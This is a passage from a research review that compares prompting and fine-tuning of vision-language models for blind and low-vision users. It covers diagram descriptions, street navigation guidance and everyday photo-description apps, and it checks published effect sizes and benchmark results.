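| Change | Succinct | Diverse | Summary | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided generation, GPT-4o mini | 0.18 | −0.13 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
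| Guided generation, untuned 2B | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Guided generation, tuned 2B | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Tuning, 2B, plain prompt | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Tuning, 2B, guided generation | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Tuning, 7B, plain prompt | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.14 | −0.54 | −0.74 | −0.17 |
| Tuning, 7B, guided generation | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
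| Both together, 2B | −0.09 | 0.90 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Both together, 7B | 1.69 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Each average is the mean of five effects. For guided generation on the tuned 2B model it is

(0.17 + 0.47 + 0.57 + 0.92 + 0.77) / 5 = 2.90 / 5 = 0.58

On these figures, guided generation slightly harmed the 2B model before training and clearly helped it afterwards. Training helped the 2B model but had little effect on the 7B model or made it worse. Combining the two helped both models, although more than half of the 7B model's average comes from succinctness. A gain in succinctness is still useful, because three of the BLV teachers independently stressed in interviews that descriptions should not be too long.

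With two sets of 40 ratings, the 95% margin of error on a single effect is roughly ±0.44. Averaging five effects narrows the margin somewhat, but not by much if one teacher's ratings tend to rise and fall together. The 0.28 for GPT-4o mini and the −0.15 for the untuned 2B model could therefore easily be due to chance. The margin also accounts only for the choice of diagrams. Another teacher might have had different tastes, and one person's ratings can't be used to estimate how much tastes vary between teachers.

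### Why the effects do not add up

The reported effects of training and guided generation can't simply be added to get their joint effect, because the total depends on which comes first. Starting from the untuned 2B model with a plain prompt, adding guided generation and then training gives −0.15 + 0.52 = 0.37, close to the reported joint effect of 0.36. Training first and then adding guided generation gives 0.49 + 0.58 = 1.07, almost three times as much. The numbers therefore can't all be differences between the same four averages, because both orders would then give the same total.

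This is partly because each effect is a difference in ratings divided by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings being compared. A gain of 0.3 points is an effect of 1.0 if the standard deviation is 0.3, but only 0.3 if it is 1.

GPT-4o mini's largest effect, 0.76 for open-ended questions, comes from a rise of a quarter of a point in the mean rating, from 2.88 to 3.13. These figures would result if a teacher gave a 3 to 35 of the 40 descriptions in each set, a 2 to the other five plain descriptions, and a 4 to the other five guided ones. Ten ratings would then account for the whole effect. If the standard deviation were 0.8, the same rise would be an effect of 0.31, and GPT-4o mini's average effect would fall from 0.28 to 0.19.

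Teachers also differ in how strict they are. The next table shows the BLV teachers' raw ratings, averaged over the five qualities. Kang and colleagues' published averages differ slightly because they include the interpretiveness rating.

| Model | Plain prompt | Guided generation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.94 | 3.09 |
| 2B, untuned | 3.29 | 3.23 |
| 2B, tuned | 2.64 | 3.20 |
| 7B, untuned | 4.17 | 4.26 |
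| 7B, tuned | 4.14 | 4.09 |

GPT-4o mini seems to do worse here than an untuned model with 2 billion parameters, which is hard to believe. A stricter judge probably rated GPT-4o mini. Kang and colleagues therefore warn readers to compare raw ratings only within a pair, that is, along a row of this table.

The effects of training, however, come from comparing one row with another. In the plain-prompt column, the 2B model's average falls from 3.29 to 2.64 after training, and all five ratings fall with it, yet the reported effect of training is +0.49. Cohen's d always has the same sign as the difference between the means, so the +0.49 must come from ratings that are not in the tables, or from an adjustment for strictness that Kang and colleagues do not describe. The effects of guided generation are easier to trust, because the same teacher probably rated both sets of descriptions.

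### The gain of 1.67 standard deviations

In the paper's introduction, Kang and colleagues report that preference training raised BLV teachers' ratings of the 2B model's usefulness by an average of 1.67 standard deviations, much more than any of these averages. The abstract doesn't include this figure. They posted a first version in March 2025 and published the conference version in July, and the tables in both list the same effect sizes.

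No average in those tables comes close. Across the three kinds of usefulness, the 2B model gained an average of 0.50 from training with the plain prompt, 0.48 from training with guided generation, 0.32 from both changes together, and 0.75 from guided generation after training. The largest single effect on usefulness is 1.01.

Two effects for open-ended questions add up to 1.67: the effect of training when the model used guided generation (0.90) and the effect of guided generation on the trained model (0.77). Adding them makes no sense, because both comparisons end at the same trained model with guided generation, so the sum counts part of the improvement twice. The match may also be a coincidence.

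Another headline result in the same passage has a similar problem. Kang and colleagues trained BLIP-2, an older model that matches images with text, to find the right description for a diagram. In the introduction, they report that it beat a version trained on photograph captions from COCO by 65 percentage points. On the diagrams, the first description the model returned was right 58.5% of the time after training on the Sightation data and 25.0% after training on COCO, a lead of 33.5 points. One gets 65 only by subtracting the COCO-trained model's score on diagrams from the Sightation-trained model's score on photographs, 90.0%. The 1.67 may have arisen from a similar slip. Without an explanation from Kang and colleagues, the figures in the tables are the ones to use, despite the doubts about them.

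### Does a gain from prompting reveal missing data?

Guided generation helped even GPT-4o mini. Kang and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's pretraining data under-represent the needs and preferences of blind and low-vision people. They seem to reason that a model that had learned these preferences would not need the guidance.

The gain has several other possible explanations. Guided generation makes the model process the diagram twice and write down details before it composes the paragraph, and this extra computation might improve a description for anyone. The sighted teachers also rated GPT-4o mini's guided descriptions a little higher overall (3.35 against 3.22) and much higher for succinctness (3.53 against 2.78), so at least some of the improvement doesn't look specific to blind readers.

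The plain prompt may also have been at fault, because it didn't tell the model who would read the text. A human expert given the same instructions would probably write for a sighted reader too, however much they knew about blind pupils. Kang and colleagues could have tested this with a third prompt that asked for a description for a blind reader in a single pass. If that prompt had raised the ratings as much as guided generation did, the questions and answers would have been unnecessary.

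The prompt's success counts slightly against missing data as an explanation. The question-writing prompt contains no information about what blind people like, only that they will rely on the text. If this was enough to improve the description, GPT-4o mini must already have learned something about what such a reader needs. The training data may still have contained too few descriptions suited to blind readers to make them the model's default. But developers also shape a model's default style after pretraining, when they train it to be a helpful assistant, and we can't tell from a gain in prompting which of these is the cause.

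The 2B model's results further weaken the inference that GPT-4o mini's gain reflects missing pretraining data. Guided generation slightly lowered the 2B model's ratings before fine-tuning. If a gain were a sign of missing data, this loss would suggest that the 2B model's data were adequate, which is implausible. More likely, the small model could not make good use of a longer prompt. How much a prompt helps depends on the model's ability as well as its data, so GPT-4o mini's gain is very weak evidence about its pretraining.

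### Captions and descriptions on the web

Kang and colleagues argue on their conference poster that developers often train models to write captions, which leaves out blind people who need descriptions. They take the distinction from *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021). A description replaces an image, while a caption accompanies one the reader can see. For example, the caption under a photograph in an article on bananas says that Cavendish bananas are the main variety on the world market, which doesn't tell a blind reader what the photograph shows. The description, which a screen reader would read aloud, is "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas".

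Kreiss and colleagues sampled 10,000 articles from the 2020 English Wikipedia. They estimated that about 91% of images had a caption and only 6% had alt text, the hidden field that holds descriptions for screen readers. Some of that alt text was just the words "alt text" or "Image". They built a dataset called Concadia from 96,918 images that had both a caption and alt text. Its descriptions contain more adjectives and common nouns, such as "white shirt" and "dark hair", while its captions contain more names of people and places.

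The researchers then showed 277 online participants images, each paired with a description or a caption. Participants found descriptions more useful for imagining the picture, but captions taught them more that they couldn't have learned from the image. The same differences appeared between texts from two simple models, one trained on descriptions and the other on captions. This suggests that a model trained mostly on captions will tend to write captions. The participants could see the images, so the experiment doesn't establish which descriptions blind people would choose.

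The argument doesn't fully apply to today's models, because developers of large web datasets often collect alt text and call it captions. Kreiss and colleagues themselves class Conceptual Captions, one such dataset, as descriptions. In theory, then, many models have learned from millions of texts that people wrote to replace images.

In practice, such texts often leave out what a blind reader needs. Kamath and colleagues treat LAION's captions as alt text, and estimate that only 1.7% give a visible number of objects. The figure is 10.4% in COCO, whose annotators were told to describe the picture. Good descriptions therefore seem scarce on the web, because of both what people write in the alt text field and how often they fill it in.

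Neither study looked at school diagrams, where a reader needs to know what leads to what. The BLIP-2 test provides limited evidence on them. Before any extra training, the model's first-choice description of a diagram was right 37.1% of the time. Training on COCO's short photograph captions lowered this to 25.0%. Ordinary captions seem to be poor preparation for long descriptions of diagrams, but the test involved no blind readers and can't separate the effect of their preferences from that of the unfamiliar kind of image.

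### Can prompting replace the training?

Kang and colleagues also infer that prompting alone cannot reproduce the benefit of training on their dataset. They even call good alignment with BLV readers a prerequisite for any gain from prompting. The 2B model's results fit this view. Guided generation did not help it before training but raised its average from 2.64 to 3.20 afterwards, with the same teacher probably judging both sets.

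The other models do not fit the 2B model's pattern. GPT-4o mini seemed to gain from guided generation without any training on the dataset. The 7B model showed the reverse pattern. Guided generation raised its average rating slightly before training, from 4.17 to 4.26, and lowered it slightly afterwards, from 4.14 to 4.09. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to think that the 7B model needed training before it could use the prompt. Kang and colleagues leave this comparison out of their table of guided-generation effects, though they acknowledge that larger models can already make some use of the prompt and depend less on fine-tuning.

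Prompting may thus work only if the model is large enough. A model has to keep track of the diagram, six questions with their answers and a paragraph of instructions, and then choose what to include. A 2B model may manage this only after training on similar descriptions. The 7B model's size could also leave it with less to gain from training, since its descriptions were already closer to those of the models it was copying. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the larger model received a lighter form of training.

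The same training also seems to have had opposite effects on the two models. Kang and colleagues report that the BLV teachers found the 2B model's descriptions much more interpretive after training, and the 7B model's much more factual. If the dataset taught a clear preference of blind readers, both models should have shifted the same way. But the reported effects on this rating are hard to trust. For the 7B model with the plain prompt, the effect is −3.14, while the raw mean falls only from 2.35 to 2.23. Whole-number ratings with these means vary too much for such a small change to produce an effect close to that size.

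In two direct comparisons, the BLV teachers rated a smaller model with both training and guided generation above a larger, untuned model with a plain prompt. Averaged over the five qualities, the tuned 7B model scored 4.35 against 3.71 for the untuned 72B model, and the tuned 2B model scored 4.27 against 4.15 for the untuned 7B model. The sighted teachers preferred the larger model both times. These results are useful to a school that wants to run a small model on its own computers, but they do not show what training adds to prompting, because the larger models were given only the plain prompt. Kang and colleagues had too few BLV teachers to test guided generation on the 72B model.

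If training did help the 2B model, it is unclear which part of the training helped. The preferences came from sighted people, so any benefit to blind readers depended on the two groups wanting some of the same things. The benefit could also have come from imitating larger models. Researchers could test this by training the 2B model on the same descriptions without the preference pairs and asking BLV teachers to compare the two versions. Kang and colleagues trained a 2B model by imitation alone, on a related set of descriptions, but only a model evaluated it. With the plain prompt, the imitation-trained model scored 3.73, the DPO-trained model 3.33 and the untuned model 3.31. These scores are a reason to doubt that the preference pairs helped, but not proof that they didn't, because the judge model agreed more with sighted teachers than with BLV teachers.

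*Small yet Assistive* (2026) describes a model with 500 million parameters that also learned from a larger model's descriptions, and was then rewarded for mentioning directions, distances and hazards. Its score for spatial information rose by 19.3% relative to the untrained version. Several rounds of specialised training can make a model lose earlier skills, so it needed a final stage of training to restore the general quality of its descriptions.

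Kang and colleagues tested only one prompt design. It included neither guidelines for describing diagrams nor examples of descriptions that blind teachers had liked. It also left out the lesson in which a diagram appears, although a pupil reading about food chains needs different details from one reading about classification. Kreiss and colleagues found that such context helps. Giving one of their models the paragraph next to a Wikipedia image raised its score on CIDEr, which measures shared wording with human descriptions, from 0.21 to 0.23. With the image's caption as context, the score rose to 0.28. These models had learned to use context during training, so the gains only suggest that context would also help in a prompt.

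In *Towards Blind and Low-Vision Accessibility of Lightweight VLMs and Custom LLM-Evals*, Baghel, Rathore and colleagues (2025) did test a long list of guidelines, but on videos instead of diagrams. They gave SmolVLM2, a small open model, 42 professional rules for describing video to blind audiences. For outdoor videos, the 500-million-parameter version's CIDEr score rose from 0.116 to 0.207, so even a very small model can apparently change its wording in response to guidelines. The score was only 0.131 when the prompt also included an existing human description of the video, so more material in the prompt did not always help.

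A higher score partly reflects a shared style rather than better descriptions, because the reference texts came from another model that had followed the same 42 rules. A model that judged the descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10 gave both the 500-million-parameter version and a 2.2-billion-parameter version less than 2 for accuracy, even with the guidelines and the human description in the prompt. No blind people took part in the ratings.

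GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL date from 2024, and much stronger models have since appeared. If the ability to use a long prompt grows with a model's general ability, prompting should now improve diagram descriptions more than it did in this study. A fair test would give a 2026 model several prompts, including one that only says who the reader is, and have at least two BLV teachers rate each description. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) still lists comparing AI systems on science and mathematics images as future work, along with checking datasets against questions that blind people actually ask.

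## Guiding blind pedestrians from street images

Guiding a blind pedestrian is harder than describing a diagram to a blind pupil, because hazards move and mistakes are more likely to hurt someone. A wrong distance, for example, can cause a collision. A prompt can change how a model words its guidance, but it may do little to correct errors in judging how far away a lamp post is.

### The GuideDog dataset

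In *GuideDog*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on this task. They collected 22,084 street images from YouTube walking-tour videos filmed in 46 countries. They based three standards for guidance on research into blind people's mobility and advice from organisations such as Vision Australia and Be My Eyes. Guidance should describe the surroundings, give the type, direction and distance of each obstacle, and end with a short summary of which way to go. Directions follow a clock face, with 12 o'clock straight ahead, and distances are in steps.

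Several models generated the labels. GPT-4o described the scene, a detector looked for 80 kinds of object that matter to blind pedestrians, and a depth model estimated how far away each one was. At 0.7 metres per step, an object 2.8 metres away became "four steps" away. A multimodal model, apparently GPT-4o again, picked out the dangerous objects and wrote the guidance. Three sighted annotators then checked and corrected some of the labels, producing 2,106 "gold" labels for testing and leaving 19,978 unchecked "silver" ones.

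One gold label, for example, meets all three standards. It places the user on a cobbled path in a lively street, with shops on the left. It lists shop displays about three steps away at 10 o'clock, and pedestrians four to five steps ahead between 11 and 1 o'clock. It then advises the user to "move slightly to your right where there's more open space".

The average label is 126 words long and takes about 50 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute. Many blind people listen to speech much faster, but the pedestrians in the example would still have moved on before the guidance ended.

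Apart from the standards, GuideDog consists of proxy data, because sighted people filmed the streets and checked the labels. Kim and colleagues compared 50 clips from their source videos, which are walking tours, with 50 from EgoBlind, a collection of videos filmed by blind people. The person filming stood still in 21 of the EgoBlind clips, and a cane was visible in 21, but neither occurred in any of the walking-tour clips.

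### Three examples against 20,000 labels

Kim and colleagues tested the open model Qwen2.5-VL with and without three examples in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on the silver labels with LoRA. For the main score, GPT-4o graded each answer against the gold label from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash served as a second judge, and 14 people rated answers for 86 of the images.

| Model | GPT-based score, no examples | GPT-based score, three examples | Gemini-based score, no examples | Human rating (1 to 5) |
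|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.230 | 0.319 | 0.330 | 2.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 0.541 | 0.529 | 0.589 | 3.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.462 | 0.481 | 0.664 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.490 | 0.505 | 0.651 | 3.90 |

On the GPT-based score, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL's result by 0.311, about three and a half times as much as adding examples to the prompt did. Even without examples, the prompt included instructions to address a visually impaired person, go through the hazards from 10 to 2 o'clock, and give distances and reasons, so vague instructions can't explain the model's poor initial performance. This makes the result better evidence for fine-tuning than the study of school diagrams, where the plain prompt didn't specify the reader.

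The examples in the prompt had less chance to help than the training did. The published prompt contains three sample texts without the photographs they describe, so the model could learn the format from them but not how to judge a distance in a picture. The training also used almost 20,000 labels, far more than the three examples in the prompt. It took about an hour on four graphics processors, so most of the effort must have gone into building the labels.

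### How the ranking depends on the judge

The fine-tuned model does better than GPT-4o on the GPT-based score and, when neither model is given examples, on simple measures of shared wording with the gold labels. GPT-4o does better on the Gemini-based score and in the human ratings. Kim and colleagues describe the two automatic judges' rankings as consistent, which is roughly true of the whole list but not of the top three. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first when it was the judge, possibly because it gives higher scores to answers like its own.

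Kim and colleagues' test design probably favours the fine-tuned model. The model trained on silver labels, and the gold labels used to score it are corrected versions of labels from the same process. It could therefore learn which hazards the labels usually include and how they are worded. If a street has a bollard on the left and a bin on the right, and the gold label mentions only the bollard, an answer that warned about the bin might be just as useful but would lose marks. GPT-4o helped to write the labels and so shares some of their style, but it had not trained on thousands of them. The images also come from only 269 videos, and Kim and colleagues don't mention keeping whole videos out of the training set, so the model may have trained on other frames from the same walks as the test images.

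The human ratings avoid the comparison with a gold label, but the raters were student volunteers, and nothing in the paper indicates that any of them were blind. They rated how well the guidance met the three standards, not whether a blind person could walk safely by following it. Still, all three judges agree that fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-VL much better at this task, though it remains doubtful whether it overtook GPT-4o.

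### Wording and distance

The fine-tuned model appears to have learned wording more fully than perception. In the human ratings for each standard, it came within 0.09 points of GPT-4o on the closing summary and direction, but trailed by 0.35 on obstacles and 0.51 on surroundings.

Kim and colleagues also tested perception directly with multiple-choice questions. To test depth perception, they marked two objects in an image and asked which was closer and, separately, which was farther. A model had to get both right, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 22.2% before fine-tuning and 41.5% afterwards, while GPT-4o scored 67.1%. If a model can judge some pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, a score of 41.5% means it can judge about 22% of pairs, since (41.5 − 25)/75 = 0.22. The equivalent for GPT-4o is 56%.

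Fine-tuning therefore taught the model more than style, probably because the silver labels contained distances from a dedicated depth model, so Qwen2.5-VL could learn to estimate the number of steps from a picture. Its object recognition fell from 85.7% to 83.9%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to wrongly detected objects in the silver labels, but the difference is only about 8 of 435 questions and could be due to chance.

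An instruction cannot correct a model's wrong distance estimate. If a pole is 2.1 metres away and the model estimates 4.2, telling it to answer in steps produces "six steps" instead of "three steps". The answer is in the right format, but the user still walks into the pole. A prompt could tell the model to leave out distances or express uncertainty, but this works only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. The open models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested were poor at this.

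Asking a model the same question again may not help either. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, asked several older models each question 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the chairs correctly every time in some scenes and never in others, so taking its most common answer would not have removed its errors. GPT-4o picked the nearer of two chairs almost every time in most scenes, which suggests its errors in GuideDog have more to do with cluttered streets than with the concept of distance.

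A more promising use of the prompt is to supply the missing measurement, for example from a depth sensor. GuideDog's silver labels are a rough test of this, because the model that wrote them had the detector's and depth model's results as well as the image. The student raters gave these labels 4.63 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for GPT-4o working from the image alone. The benefit is probably smaller than this gap, because the rated labels had already passed a check. The model also needs the image, since GPT-4o was rated only 2.53 when it received the list of objects and another model's caption but no image.

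Guidance can also sound right and still be unsafe. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on routes through simulated scenes, with blind people among the intended users. Guidance for a blind user counted as a success only if it got the steps, clock direction and risk right and avoided blocked routes. Molmo2-8B's guidance was the most similar to the reference texts, at 0.781 out of 1, but only 13.1% of it succeeded. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest success rate, at 43.6%, with a slightly lower similarity score of 0.767.

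### A model small enough for a phone

A model that runs on the phone needs no internet connection and keeps the user's pictures private. But it has to be small, and a small model may not use a long prompt well, as the untuned 2B model's results on school diagrams suggest. Offline use is therefore one of the better reasons to fine-tune.

Smol-VL-BLV, the 500-million-parameter model from *Small yet Assistive*, is small enough for this. It learned by distillation, which means imitating a larger model. Gemma-4-31B described 9,646 videos following professional rules for audio description, and Smol-VL-BLV trained on those descriptions.

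The next stage used GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. DPO learns from stored pairs of answers, whereas in GRPO the model writes several new answers to the same prompt and a reward function scores them. Smol-VL-BLV wrote four descriptions at a time, and training compared each score R_i with the group:

r̂_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the four scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, then μ is 0.5, σ is about 0.28, and the relative scores are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first description more probable and the last one less probable.

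The reward came from simple rules. A description earned 0.08 for each direction word such as "left" or "ahead", up to 0.24, and 0.20 for a matching distance in metres. It earned 0.40 for including a warning if Gemma's description also had one, and lost 0.30 for leaving that warning out. These rules are fast but crude, because they count direction words without checking them. "Left" earns the same whether the door is on the left or the right. The rules also subtract 0.20 for phrases such as "appears to be", which discourages the model from expressing doubt even when that would be useful.

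After a final round of training on 50 selected descriptions, all of the model's descriptions of 458 test videos contained direction words and distances, up from 29% and 45% respectively before any of this training. But a judge model rated their accuracy at only 2.42 out of 10, up from 1.09. Only 5% of the descriptions mentioned a step or change of level. Many of the videos probably had none, but *Small yet Assistive* treats the low figure as a gap and attributes it to the rarity of stairs and kerbs in the training videos. Fine-tuning data can thus have the same kind of shortage as web data.

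GRPO's own contribution is uncertain. It raised the share of descriptions with direction words from 51% to 88%, but the share with distances barely changed, from 20% to 22%. The rise to 100% came with the 50 selected descriptions. In a separate comparison, DPO scored no better than the untrained model, while GRPO scored 4.19 overall, against 3.97 for imitation alone. But the two scores behind the 3.97 are 4.38 and 3.98, which average 4.18, so GRPO's lead almost disappears. GRPO did better than imitation alone on navigation and worse on general description.

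Training also only partly made up for the model's small size. It raised the model's spatial score by 19.3%, from 3.21 to 3.83 out of 10, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is six times larger, scored 5.43 without this training. A phone that can run the larger model might not need the specialised one.

Smol-VL-BLV takes up 442 megabytes and runs offline on a mid-range phone, the Samsung Galaxy A55. It needs 27.1 seconds per image, during which someone walking at one metre a second would cover 27 metres. The same model took 2.4 seconds on a Mac; the phone was slower because it could use only its main processor. About 25 of the 27 seconds are spent processing the image and the prompt. Adding GuideDog's three examples to the prompt, at roughly 250 words, would take some nine seconds more per image unless the app could store them in processed form. This is another argument for training, because a trained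 model has already learned the format and doesn't need the examples.

Twenty sighted raters gave the model an average of 4.1 out of 5 on five demonstration videos, but *Small yet Assistive* acknowledges that the model is not reliable enough for blind people to walk independently. Kim and colleagues also advise against using models trained on GuideDog as a person's only navigation aid.

### Video and the timing of warnings

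Still images leave out much of what makes walking dangerous. An escalator or a revolving door can look harmless in a single frame. A system also has to decide when to speak, which is hard to test with still images. *From White Canes to Edge AI* lists reliance on still images among the main weaknesses of current tests.

For *Time-Aware Assistive Navigation* (2026), Kuribayashi, Shangguan and Ohn-Bar worked with ten blind people and professional mobility guides to find out how to time guidance well. The guides gave brief, frequent cues but advised silence at junctions, where a blind person needs to concentrate on the traffic. They also avoided numerical distances, preferring phrases like "keep walking straight", whereas GuideDog uses step counts. A model trained on one set of standards may therefore learn habits that some guides would correct.

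Kuribayashi and colleagues then built a set of 67,000 short simulated videos. In 79% of them, the right response was to say nothing. GPT-4o, with examples in its prompt, had an F1 score of 0.451 for timing. LLaVA-1.6 7B scored 0.575 with examples and 0.572 after ordinary fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone did not improve on examples. Its score rose to 0.776 when the researchers added its recent instructions and a route plan to the input, and trained it to give a reason before each instruction. The models prompted with examples apparently did not receive this extra input, so a fuller prompt might have helped them too.

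The fine-tuned models also guided a simulated pedestrian along 12 routes. The share of successful walks rose from 4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 44% with the extra input and reasons, and to 50% with further training on timing. Even with the best model, the pedestrian had 0.6 collisions a minute, although it followed instructions automatically and never misheard them.

Results on real footage are also poor. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 hours of video, about 44 of them from visually impaired people. GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100 when answering questions about the videos, but 21.9 when it had to give warnings without being asked. It scored 6.0 for crosswalks and 8.7 for pedestrian lights. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and stronger models may do better, but none of these studies tested one. Liu and colleagues recommend training on data centred on blind people, but they did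 not try it.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) did try it in *PAVE*, using questions about videos that blind people had recorded. The open model InternVL2.5-8B answered 54.4% correctly without training and 55.6% after training on the dataset's original answers. The researchers then had Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrite weak answers to meet six criteria from research on blind people's preferences, such as accurate directions and conciseness, and four people checked the results. Training on this version, with the same questions and prompt, raised accuracy to 62.9%. As with GuideDog, the test may exaggerate the gain, because its reference answers had been rewritten in the same way.

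Prompting still improved one model after training. Li and colleagues wrote separate instructions for different types of question, asking for directions relative to the user in answer to "where" questions and plain facts in answer to "what" questions. Compared with a simple prompt, these instructions raised the accuracy of a trained InternVL2.5-8B from 62.5% to 66.1%, but made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding GRPO brought InternVL2.5-8B to 67.0%. The researchers did not test the instructions on untrained models, so their study can't show how well prompting would work without training.

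The final model answered 75.1% of safety questions correctly, up from 46.5% without training. Li and colleagues describe two examples in which every model they tested failed, trained or not. In one, the model had to update its direction to an exit after the camera had turned. In the other, it had to spot a hazard in badly blurred video.

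## Describing everyday photographs and following users' own instructions

Blind people often use AI assistants for everyday tasks, such as reading the cooking time on a packet or checking a shirt for stains. With Be My AI, a popular assistant in the Be My Eyes app, the user takes a photograph, hears a description and can then ask questions. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people and found that 77% used Be My AI to identify products.

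The model behind such an app receives the photograph but not the reason for taking it. Someone who photographs a packet of soup might want to know the salt content, the flavour or the expiry date, and a description that covers everything takes a long time to hear. Some of the information the model lacks is specific to this user at this moment, so no training set could contain it.

### Accuracy in daily use

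In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 20 blind and low-vision people to spend two weeks in late 2024 using an app that describes photographs. The researchers built the app themselves, modelling it on commercial ones, because those don't give researchers usage data. GPT-4o first described each photograph in one sentence, and participants could then ask questions and fill in a short survey. The researchers collected 551 entries and checked the model's statements against the photographs.

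Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of the entries. The photographs contained enough information to answer 549 of these questions. GPT-4o answered 56.6% of them correctly and another 6.4% correctly but incompletely. It gave false information in 22.2% of cases and declined to answer in 10.8%. Most of the rest were technical failures.

About 8% of the opening descriptions contained false information, compared with 22% of answers. The accuracy scores make the gap look larger, because the 91.8% of descriptions rated accurate only had to contain no false statement, while an answer also had to be complete to count as correct. Each description was a single sentence, which left few chances for error, and people tended to ask about less obvious details or small print.

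Reading text caused the most trouble. Of 156 questions about text or graphics, 35% got answers containing false information and 18% were refused. Some errors were dangerous but hard to notice, such as confusing a 100 mg dose with a 200 mg one. The refusals were inconsistent. GPT-4o read out one man's letter, including details of his salary, but refused to read similar personal details for another participant.

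Participants still rated their satisfaction at 4.1 out of 5 and their trust at 3.8, which suggests that they missed many of the errors. When one man asked whether a cheese had blue mould on it, GPT-4o answered that it had none, and he learned otherwise only because a friend looked. In an earlier diary study, 16 people rated their satisfaction with an older captioning model at only 2.8 (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*). Users liked the newer app more, but satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy when they can't check the answers.

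Gonzalez Penuela and Jung's team suspect that training on human feedback rewards plausible answers over admissions of doubt, and that blind people have too little say in this training, but they tested neither explanation. Their app asked GPT-4o for a useful one-sentence description but gave it no other instructions about how to answer or when to express uncertainty, so a better prompt might have prevented some of the errors.

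### What blind users tried to control

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when blind people write more elaborate prompts themselves. They taught 11 people several prompting techniques in a laboratory, using Be My AI. The participants then used the app in daily life for ten days and discussed the results in an interview. The study covers 418 interactions, 363 of them from the diary period.

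Participants often wanted to hear less. In the diary interactions, they entered a median of 10 words and received a median of 160. The app did not accept a question with the first photograph, so someone looking for her keys had to hear about the rest of the room first. Six of the 11 found this a serious limitation. Participants also wanted directions relative to their own hand or a familiar landmark, because "top left of the image" is little help to someone who can't see it.

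| Technique | Example | How participants used it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the answer | "Helpful" | Ten tried it in the laboratory, but six disliked it, mainly because it was vague |
| Asking for more or less detail | "Less details" | Six used it during the diary period, usually with a specific instruction |
| Stating a goal | "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" | Nine tried it in the laboratory, and eight favoured it in the final interviews |
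| Giving a reason | Asking about cups near the soup "because I don't want to spill anything" | Only five tried it in the laboratory, where it was the hardest to grasp |
| Splitting up the task | Asking which shelf a box is on, then where along the shelf | Nine used it during the diary period, though the researchers had not set out to teach it |
| Describing the object | "The sanitizer has the blue cap" | Ten liked it in the laboratory, but it appeared in under 7% of diary interactions |

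Stating a goal worked well because it gave Be My AI information that only the user had. One man found that the app kept applying his goal to later photographs in the same conversation, which saved him time. But it did not carry preferences over to new conversations, so people had to repeat them.

Describing an object was less practical, because the user has to know what it looks like. One woman was unsure what her keychain looked like. Another was searching for Pop-Tarts and could add only that they were "maybe strawberry flavor".

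Participants also devised their own techniques. One woman said that her next photograph would show her hand touching a bottle, and asked which way to move it. Another explained that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame, and the app then described the objects around the one she wanted.

Challenging a suspicious answer could help too. When the app read the price on a dog bed's label as $699.90, one man asked whether it was actually $69.99, and the app corrected itself. But it may have accepted his figure without checking the photograph again. Users also have to suspect an error before they can challenge it, and some participants accepted wrong readings of microwave and washing-machine controls.

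Other requests failed however users worded them. The app avoided estimating the depth of snow and could not give the dimensions of a sofa. It gave general photography advice, such as holding the camera steady, even when the problem was that the label was out of frame. One woman asked how to photograph a bottle and tried many angles and distances, but never got a clear picture.

### The effort of prompting

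Most interactions in the diary period were short. In 286 of the 363, participants got what they wanted after a median of two rounds of conversation. In another 53, they did not, and stopped after a median of three. The remaining 24 took a median of 10.5 rounds, with mixed results; in one, a woman spent ten rounds finding ranch dressing in her refrigerator.

The long conversations also contained the most prompting techniques. People are more likely to try these techniques when a task is going badly, so this doesn't mean that the techniques caused the difficulty. Zamiri Zeraati and Cao's team did not compare answers to the same photograph with and without each technique, so the evidence that a technique worked comes mainly from participants' judgments.

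Even after the training, participants mostly asked questions. One woman said she usually forgot about the other techniques because asking for what she wanted came more naturally. Participants used some form of customisation in 54% of unhurried interactions and 46% of hurried ones. The difference is small, but several participants wanted shorter answers when they were in a hurry and had the least time to ask for them, and one suggested a "hurry" button.

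Writing better prompts therefore takes time and practice, and whether it is fair to expect disabled users to do this work is a separate question. An app could reduce the work by remembering their preferences or adding the relevant context itself.

### Context from the webpage

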